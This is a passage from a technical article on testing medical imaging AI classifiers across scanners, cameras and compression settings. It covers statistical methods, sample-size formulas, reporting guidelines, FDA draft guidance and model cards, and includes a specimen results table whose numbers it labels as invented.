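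The wider range is partly a product of the method. In the worst group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, so the classifier had flagged nearly everyone. Clustering on predictions tends to collect flagged images in one group, and accuracy there is the share of patients who have the disease, in this case 61%. This team's earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues), reported 5% accuracy on a group of 738 skin lesions, only 17 of them malignant. The same effect may explain that result.

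The search picked up differences in acquisition. The groups in the radiograph study were more strongly associated with the view and the direction of the X-ray beam than with age or sex, though the study did not examine scanner makes. A safer way to look for unrecorded devices would be to cluster on image features alone, then check the clusters against known devices on images that still have headers. The evaluator also needs new images to confirm any group a search finds.

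### Metrics affected by prevalence and sample size

Precision, another name for positive predictive value, is a poor metric for comparing devices because it depends on how common the disease is among each device's patients. With sensitivity $S$, specificity $C$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S\pi}{S\pi+(1-C)(1-\pi)}$$

Average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, has the same problem. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), it falls from 0.918 to 0.463 when prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, although the ROC curve does not change. Random guessing would score 0.50 at the higher prevalence and 0.05 at the lower.

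The 6% gap between Fujifilm and Carestream is a difference in average precision, so it could also mean that the findings were rarer among Fujifilm patients. Ilse and colleagues also found lower average precision for outpatients and people under 40, groups in which disease is presumably less common. Comparing AUCs would have avoided this problem. If a clinic needs to know the precision, the evaluator can use the formula to calculate it for every device at the same prevalence.

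Choosing between models by average precision can also disadvantage some patients. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that when prevalence differs enough between two groups, this method favours improvements in the group where the disease is more common.

The expected calibration error depends on sample size, as Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval*, their paper on a software package for subgroup analysis. The usual method sorts patients into bins by score and measures the gap between the average score and the disease rate in each bin. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every patient in a bin a score of 0.2. With 10 patients, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10, and with 1,000 patients about 0.01. The classifier will therefore look badly calibrated on a rare device even if it is well calibrated. Sutariya and Petersen provide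 a version of the measure that corrects for sample size.

### Labels that depend on the device

The device can influence the labels as well as the classifier. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the agreement between dermatologists grading acne photographs differed between iPhones and Android phones. That study attributed the difference to how the phones process colour.

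If specialists label the same images that the classifier reads, a device's poor image quality can go unnoticed. Suppose that 100 patients have a retinal lesion and that a camera blurs 20 of the lesions so badly that neither the specialist nor the classifier can see them. The specialist labels those 20 patients healthy. If the classifier finds 72 of the other 80 lesions, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 72%.

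The best protection against labeling errors that differ by device is a diagnosis that does not depend on the test image, such as a laboratory result or the later clinical record that the Moorfields team used. If the same patients have images from several devices, specialists can label the best image and apply that label to the others. If neither is possible, two specialists can label a sample of images from each device. This shows whether their agreement differs between devices, but not whether both missed the same lesions.

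### How many cases each device needs

To estimate a sensitivity of $p$ to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

diseased cases. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, that is 139 cases per device. In a screening population where 1% have the disease, it takes some 13,900 people per device to find them.

Most teams will add known cases to the test set. This does not bias sensitivity if the added cases resemble those in the screening programme. Cancers from a clinic for women with symptoms may not, because they are likely to be larger and easier to see than those found at screening.

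Comparing two devices takes more cases. For an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, a study needs about 199 diseased cases on each device. For a difference between 0.90 and 0.85, it needs about 686. These numbers assume different patients on each device. Studies that scan the same cases on both devices, as the pathology studies did, usually need fewer.

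Few subgroup analyses have enough people in each group. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups equally, estimates that detecting a gap of 0.05 in error rates requires roughly 8,000 people per group. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark was that large, and the median group had 308 people. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 57 of 156 subgroups had enough people for the planned comparison.

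If each patient contributes $m$ images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two images from the same patient, the required number of images grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With two eyes per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 139 independent cases needed become 209 eyes. The effect is much larger for video. The German capsule test used 15,298 frames from ten patients' videos, about 1,530 from each. Even if the correlation between frames from the same patient were only 0.1, all those frames would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The evaluator can account for this in a confidence interval by using a bootstrap that resamples whole patients instead of images and recalculates the result each time.

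### Comparing many devices

If an evaluator tests ten devices, one of them will probably look bad by chance. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.90 on all ten devices and each device has 50 diseased cases. The standard error for one device is 0.042, and the lowest of ten results is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. The measured sensitivity will therefore be about 0.83 on the worst device and about 0.96 on the best.

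Running many significance tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Sutariya and Petersen correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. They also compare each group with all the others combined instead of with each one separately, so ten devices need 10 tests instead of 45.

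No correction for multiple comparisons works if the evaluator looks at the results, picks the device that seems worst and tests only that one, because picking it already involved comparing all the devices. The strata therefore belong in the analysis plan, written before anyone sees the results.

Partial pooling gives a more realistic estimate for a device with few cases by moving its result towards the average of all devices. If $\bar p$ is the average sensitivity, $p_d$ the result on device $d$, $n_d$ its number of diseased cases, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across devices, the adjusted estimate is

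$$\hat p_d=\bar p+w_d(p_d-\bar p),\qquad w_d=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_d}$$

Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.90, $\tau$ is 0.03, and the measured sensitivity on one device is 0.83. With 50 diseased cases, $w_d$ is one third and the adjusted sensitivity is 0.88. With 500 cases, $w_d$ is 0.83 and the adjusted sensitivity is 0.84, because a low result from so many cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

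The method assumes that the devices are broadly alike, so it can make a true outlier look better than it is. The unmodified Moorfields system on the Spectralis was such an outlier. Estimating $\tau$ from three or four devices is also hard. The evaluator should therefore keep each device's unadjusted result next to the adjusted one.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

A non-significant difference does not show that two devices are equally good. A non-inferiority test asks a more useful question, which is whether the data rule out a loss larger than the acceptable one. The evaluator fixes that loss in advance as the margin $\Delta$, and the device passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below it. If the sensitivity is really $p$ on both devices, an 80% chance of passing takes about

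$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

diseased cases per device. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, that is about 565.

The repaired Moorfields system had a lower error rate on the Spectralis than on the Topcon (3.4% against 5.5%), but the 95% interval for the difference includes error rates up to about 3.2 points higher on the Spectralis. The 116 Spectralis patients were therefore enough to rule out an increase of 5 points, but not one of 3 points. Ruling out 5 points also took some luck, because if the true error rate were 5.5% on both machines, the team would have needed about 200 Spectralis patients for an 80% chance of doing so, and about 830 for the same chance of ruling out 3 points.

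Compression tests need fewer cases because they use the same images twice. If compression changes the decision for 8% of diseased cases, equally often in each direction, about 250 cases are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points.

Testing whether compression harms performance more on one device than on another requires an interaction test, using the grid of devices and settings described for capsule endoscopy. Suppose each device has 200 diseased cases. On device A, compression causes 10 new misses and 6 new detections, so sensitivity falls by 2 percentage points (95% interval ±3.9). On device B, it causes 16 new misses and 4 new detections, so sensitivity falls by 6 points (±4.3).

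The losses from compression on devices A and B differ by 4 points, plus or minus 5.8, which could easily be due to chance. So although the loss is significant on device B and not on device A, these results don't show that compression harms device B more. The standard error of the difference between the losses is twice that of their average, so measuring the difference with the same precision takes four times as many cases.

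### Planning the compression test

The evaluator should start from the least compressed images available and record any compression already applied. The evaluator should then compress the images before the classifier's software shrinks them, as usually happens in the clinic, rather than afterwards, as in the scaphoid study.

The compression settings should include those that the devices, export tools and archives use, plus progressively stronger ones until the classifier clearly fails. For JPEG, these might be quality factors of 95, 90, 80, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The point of failure shows how much more compression the classifier can tolerate than current settings apply. A classifier that fails at 75 could be at risk if a software update changes the setting from 90 to 80, while one that still works at 30 is probably safe. If the classifier never fails, the program may be feeding it the original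 images by mistake. A losslessly compressed copy is a good control because it should leave every score unchanged.

The evaluator can test each compression setting against the non-inferiority margin, from mildest to strongest, and stop at the first failure. This fixed order keeps the chance of wrongly approving any setting no higher than the significance level of a single test, without a correction for multiple testing.

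The evaluator should record each quality factor along with the encoder's name and version, the chroma subsampling and the quantisation table, which JPEG files store. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FDIR*, read the tables in 3,716 files written by one common program and recovered the correct quality factor every time. They did not test files with custom tables, which some cameras write, so the evaluator should keep the table itself for those files. The table describes only the latest encoding, so an image saved at quality 50 and then again at 95 will appear to have a quality of 95.

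The analysis should count changed decisions as well as changes in AUC, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that compression causes 6 new misses, 5 new detections and 30 new false alarms, and removes 32 earlier false alarms. Sensitivity falls by 1 percentage point and specificity rises by 0.2, but the classifier's decision changes for 73 patients. Counting these four kinds of change separately for each device also provides the numbers for the interaction test.

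### What simulated damage can replace

Simulation works well for compression because the evaluator can run the same encoding software the clinic uses. It is less reliable for other differences between devices, which the evaluator can only approximate.

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, propose progressive stress testing, in which the evaluator alters the test images by increasing amounts. They altered chest radiographs and skin photographs in brightness, contrast, gamma (which mainly affects the mid-greys), sharpness and blur, with six levels of each. In most cases the AUC barely changed, but at a fixed threshold sensitivity and the false-alarm rate shifted, as they did on the mammography scanners.

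ViT, a transformer, and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, performed about equally well on unaltered radiographs, but ViT gave steadier results in the tests. ViT was much less robust when the team trained it without pretraining it on everyday photographs, so its design alone does not explain the advantage.

An evaluator should examine every level of an alteration, because performance does not always change steadily with the alteration's strength. Islam and colleagues show results for only one level in each direction because they found a steady change, but the sensitivity of the scaphoid classifier did not follow that pattern.

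Some evidence suggests that a model's performance on artificially damaged images predicts its performance under real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between the two on driving scenes. This supports using stress tests to choose between models, but a correlation across models does not show how much accuracy a particular model will lose on a particular scanner.

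Medical devices also differ in ways that standard simulations leave out. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) points out that researchers often add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, but the noise in real medical images has a different distribution that depends on the type of scan. Guo and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images did not improve performance on other manufacturers' scanners. A test with blur and noise would probably also have missed the Moorfields failure, which occurred on unusually clear images.

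A clinic can use simulated images to reject a fragile classifier before anyone has collected images from a new scanner. If the classifier passes, the clinic still needs to test it on real images from that scanner before relying on it.

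## How to report the results

Other gaps in these studies are in the reporting. For example, the scaphoid study gives no compression ratios, and the lung pathology study does not report how many predictions changed. Both teams probably had these numbers or could have calculated them, but a reader cannot work them out from an average.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Many journals expect authors to complete a checklist when they submit a study. For diagnostic accuracy studies of AI, the checklist is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items in the 2015 version of STARD, which was not specific to AI.

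Item 13 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the acquisition device: "Devices (manufacturer, model) that were used to capture data". It also includes a software version number, but only for the software used to build the diagnostic test. A mammography paper that lists the device as "Hologic Selenia Dimensions" and omits the workstation software version could therefore comply, even though upgrading that software can sharply change an AI system's recall rate.

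Although no item mentions compression, it belongs under item 14, which covers acquisition protocols and preprocessing "in sufficient detail to allow replication", because nobody can repeat a compression test without knowing the encoder and its settings. Item 25 covers the technical characteristics of the training and test sets, and item 31 covers confidence intervals.

A paper can satisfy all of these items without reporting any results by device. Item 21 covers "any analyses of variability in diagnostic accuracy", and item 23 covers assessments of bias "if undertaken", so a team that did no such analysis has nothing to report. In the completed checklist from one study of acoustic data, the entries for sample size and for error and bias analysis are blank.

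Two related guidelines are similarly open-ended. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, includes the image acquisition protocol and the preprocessing steps. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It calls for reporting performance in key subgroups, but its example is sociodemographic groups, not scanners.

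### Guidance from the US regulator

The most detailed recommendations on devices are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that want to sell AI products in the United States. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. That month it made finalising the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A year earlier, the FDA had put it on the B-list, which is for documents to publish if resources permit.

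Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required. With that caveat, the draft covers acquisition devices at several points:

- The label should list the specific compatible devices, or a specification they must meet, along with acceptable acquisition protocols.
- The company should describe the acquisition equipment behind its data and explain how the data represent the intended use.
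- The plan for subgroup analysis should generally include "data acquisition equipment (e.g., camera brand)".
- The label should explain performance across important subgroups, which generally include data collection equipment, and give all estimates with confidence intervals.

The FDA also warns that a model can learn features unique to particular scanners, and that confounding can occur when a single instrument produced all the images of diseased patients. If the test data have the same flaw as the training data, the problem is especially hard to detect, as the photoacoustic experiment showed.

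Some of the recommendations are too loose to reveal the failures described earlier. Grouping results by camera brand would not have separated the two Hologic mammography models, which had different recall rates. The draft suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be enough to validate a product, but three hospitals can own the same scanner, as the two dental clinics in Bangladesh did.

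Two of the recommendations on data, labelling and validation implicitly cover compression, though none mentions it. Under the first, companies should process test data only in ways that represent what the model will encounter in use, so if a hospital's archive compresses images, they should compress the test images the same way. Under the second, companies should assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk warrants it. This would include a change in an export tool's quality setting, but a company could read the recommendation without thinking of that.

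The FDA can set binding rules, called special controls, for a type of product. On 30 November 2026 it issued a final order setting them for software that analyses capsule endoscopy images (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). These controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could also use special controls to require results by acquisition device for every product of a given type.

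### How device limits reach the clinic

The simplest way to handle untested devices is to exclude them from the product's authorised use. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photographs, for use with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. A clinic with a different camera could not assume that the published accuracy applied to it, and had to buy the Topcon to use IDx-DR.

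Such a limit is clear, and it would have ruled out using the unmodified Moorfields system with the Spectralis. It does not cover software updates to the named camera, or a gateway that compresses photographs before they reach the classifier. A usable label would therefore give the camera model, the tested software versions and the lowest tested image quality.

Clinic staff may never read the label. The FDA recommends delivering important information at the point of use, such as in on-screen messages. A classifier could read the device name in each DICOM header and the quantisation table in each JPEG file, and warn the user if either was not covered by the tests. An image without a header would also need a warning, since the software cannot identify the device that produced it.

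A label can also go out of date, because a scanner update can make the published figures obsolete. The draft guidance calls this data drift, in which the systems that supply a model's input change in ways its users may not notice. It recommends a plan for monitoring such changes, but the FDA does not generally require one for most products cleared through a 510(k), its route for devices substantially equivalent to an existing one.

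### Adding imaging devices to model cards

A model card is a short summary of what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how well it works. In *Benchmarking bias*, Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) proposed that cards for medical imaging models include results by imaging device, hospital department, anatomy and appearance of the disease, as well as by social factors such as race and income. A later revision of the paper reviews publications from 2018 to 2024 and reports that none of the cards proposed for healthcare had covered such technical and biological factors. The review covered only proposals, so it doesn't show how often published studies or approved products give results by device.

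Heming and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One is for a chest radiograph classifier trained at Stanford and tested on 197,540 radiographs from a Canadian hospital group, taken with eight X-ray systems. Its overall accuracy at separating normal from abnormal images was 76%. Sensitivity and specificity differed by 23% between two of the systems, a GE and a Varian. The other card is for a classifier of small mammogram patches, which had an overall AUC of 0.975. It performed worse on images from GE scanners than on those from the other two manufacturers.

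The chest card also shows low sensitivity and high specificity in the emergency department, and the reverse in intensive care. If the GE and Varian systems served different departments, part of the gap between their results may come from differences between their patients. Readers cannot check this because the card gives results for one factor at a time. A table of results by device and department would help.

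The card calls the systems "GE Type 1" and "Varian Type 1", and another hospital cannot tell from these names whether it owns one. But the card does usefully list image quality and rotation as relevant factors that nobody studied. Compression belongs on the same list when a team has not tested it.

For each group, the cards plot the difference between the group's result and the overall result:

$$\Delta M=M_{\text{subgroup}}-M_{\text{overall}}$$

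This understates problems on common devices, which largely determine the overall result. For a metric such as sensitivity, if a device supplies a share $s$ of the diseased cases,

$$\Delta M=(1-s)\,(M_{\text{device}}-M_{\text{others}})$$

Suppose that sensitivity is 10 percentage points lower on one device than on the others. The gap on the card between that device and the overall sensitivity is 9 points if the device supplies 10% of the cases, but only 1 point if it supplies 90%, although far more patients are then affected. Comparing each device with all the others combined gives a gap of 10 points in both cases.

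An average can also hide poor performance under the conditions where a model matters most. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with 92 experts to catalogue mistakes in testing AI on surgical video. In one example, a program that outlines the instruments in each frame has much lower Dice scores in the two most important and complex phases of the operation than its mean over all frames. A systematic review in the same paper found these mistakes to be widespread in surgical AI research. A report on endoscopy or surgical video may therefore need results by phase as well as by device.

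### A specimen table

The tables below show how a study might report results for an imaginary retinal screening classifier. **All the numbers are invented.** Each patient has one photograph, and a later eye examination established the diagnosis of every patient, including those whose photograph could not be graded. The team fixed the threshold beforehand using data from other patients. Brackets after percentages and AUCs contain 95% intervals.

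| Device and software version | Patients | Excluded as ungradable (diseased) | Analysed: diseased, healthy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A, 4.2 | 1,240 | 40 (6) | 200, 1,000 | 92% (87–95) | 90% (88–92) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |
| Camera A, 5.0 | 620 | 20 (3) | 100, 500 | 95% (89–98) | 81% (77–84) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |
| Camera B, 2.1 | 500 | 100 (22) | 80, 320 | 82.5% (73–89) | 90% (86–93) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
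| Camera C, 1.3 | 66 | 6 (1) | 9, 51 | 8 of 9 (57–98) | 46 of 51 (79–96) | Too few cases |
| Not recorded | 130 | 10 (2) | 20, 100 | 75% (53–89) | 88% (80–93) | 0.90 (0.81–0.99) |
| All | 2,556 | 176 (34) | 409, 1,971 | 90% (87–93) | 88% (86–89) | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) |

The rows above the bottom one show two problems that a reader would miss from the bottom row alone. On camera A, specificity was 9 points lower with the newer software but the AUC was the same, which suggests that the scores shifted. On camera B, the classifier found 66 of the 80 diseased patients who had a gradable photograph. Another 22 diseased patients had no gradable photograph, so if the clinic does not refer ungradable patients, it finds only 66 of 102, or 65%.

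The second table compares the same photographs before and after compression, with changes in percentage points. For this comparison, the team had decided in advance to accept a loss in sensitivity of up to 5 points.

| Device and software version | JPEG quality | New misses, new detections | Change in sensitivity | New false alarms, false alarms removed | Change in specificity | Larger loss of sensitivity ruled out? |
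|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A, 4.2 | 90 | 2, 2 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 8, 8 | 0.0 ± 0.8 | Yes |
| Camera A, 4.2 | 70 | 5, 3 | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 14, 19 | +0.5 ± 1.1 | Yes |
| Camera A, 5.0 | 90 | 1, 1 | 0.0 ± 2.8 | 4, 6 | +0.4 ± 1.2 | Yes |
| Camera A, 5.0 | 70 | 3, 1 | −2.0 ± 3.9 | 6, 11 | +1.0 ± 1.6 | No |
| Camera B, 2.1 | 90 | 2, 1 | −1.3 ± 4.2 | 3, 5 | +0.6 ± 1.7 | No |
| Camera B, 2.1 | 70 | 10, 2 | −10.0 ± 8.2 | 4, 12 | +2.5 ± 2.4 | No |

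"No" covers two situations, which the text has to explain. On camera B at quality 70, there is evidence of a real loss. On camera B at quality 90, the measured loss is small, but there were too few diseased patients to rule out one above 5 points. The intervals are rough when few decisions change, so the counts need to stay in the table. (A full report would also give the counts for camera C and for the images with no recorded device.)

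A note under the table should give the encoder details recorded during the test, any compression the cameras had already applied, and whether the classifier's software shrank the images afterwards. It should also list the comparisons the team planned.

### Wording for strata too small to judge

Authors often write that performance was "consistent across devices" because no difference was significant. For camera C in the specimen, that would be misleading. Better wording would be:

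> The classifier detected 8 of 9 diseased patients photographed with camera C (95% interval 57% to 98%). Nine patients are too few to show whether it is accurate enough on this camera, so we make no claim about its performance there.

A perfect result calls for the same caution, because detecting 9 out of 9 diseased patients is still compatible with a true sensitivity of about 70%. If the study includes no diseased patients from a device, the report should still list the device in the table and state that sensitivity on it is unknown.

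The FDA draft has a similar rule. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in it to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, the subgroup does not need full statistical power, but the company should try to include a reasonable number of patients for a meaningful result. The weakness of this rule is that a company can sell a classifier for use with a device on which it has barely been tested. Listing a camera as compatible is arguably already a claim that the classifier works on it.

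### Objections to publishing results by device

Collecting images from enough patients with disease on every device is expensive, for the reasons given in the section on design, and a small company may not be able to afford it. This is an argument against demanding precise results for every device, but a company can still publish the results it already has. Most image files name the device, so dividing an existing test set by device takes little work, and a compression test reuses the same images. A company can also limit its product to the devices it has tested thoroughly, although clinics with other equipment, such as portable cameras, then couldn't use it.

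Small strata also produce noisy results, so a hospital could reject a good scanner because of three unlucky misses. Intervals and adjusted estimates reduce this risk, though some buyers may still look only at the percentages. Leaving small strata out is worse, because reviewers then can't combine them across studies, and people who use those devices may have no evidence of how well the classifier works on them. If one study reports 8 of 9 cases detected on a camera and another reports 17 of 20, a reviewer can start to estimate the classifier's sensitivity on that camera.

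Companies may also consider the results commercially sensitive. A table of results by device can reveal which scanners supplied the training data. Competitors could advertise any weakness it shows, and a manufacturer whose scanner does badly may be annoyed. Disclosing the results confidentially to regulators and customers would partly address this concern, but independent researchers could not check the figures. Secrecy is hardest to justify for devices on the label, since the company has already told customers to use them. The Swiss mammography team named the manufacturers in its results, so clinics with the Philips scanner could learn that the shared threshold did not suit their machine.

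Leo Anthony Celi, one of the researchers who proposed the expanded model cards, argues for disclosure more strongly. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that models learn not about the disease but about how the data were collected, including "what devices we use to collect this data". The Adelaide hip fracture network shows that this is not true of every model, but a buyer who sees only an overall AUC cannot tell a network like it from one that relies on the scanner.
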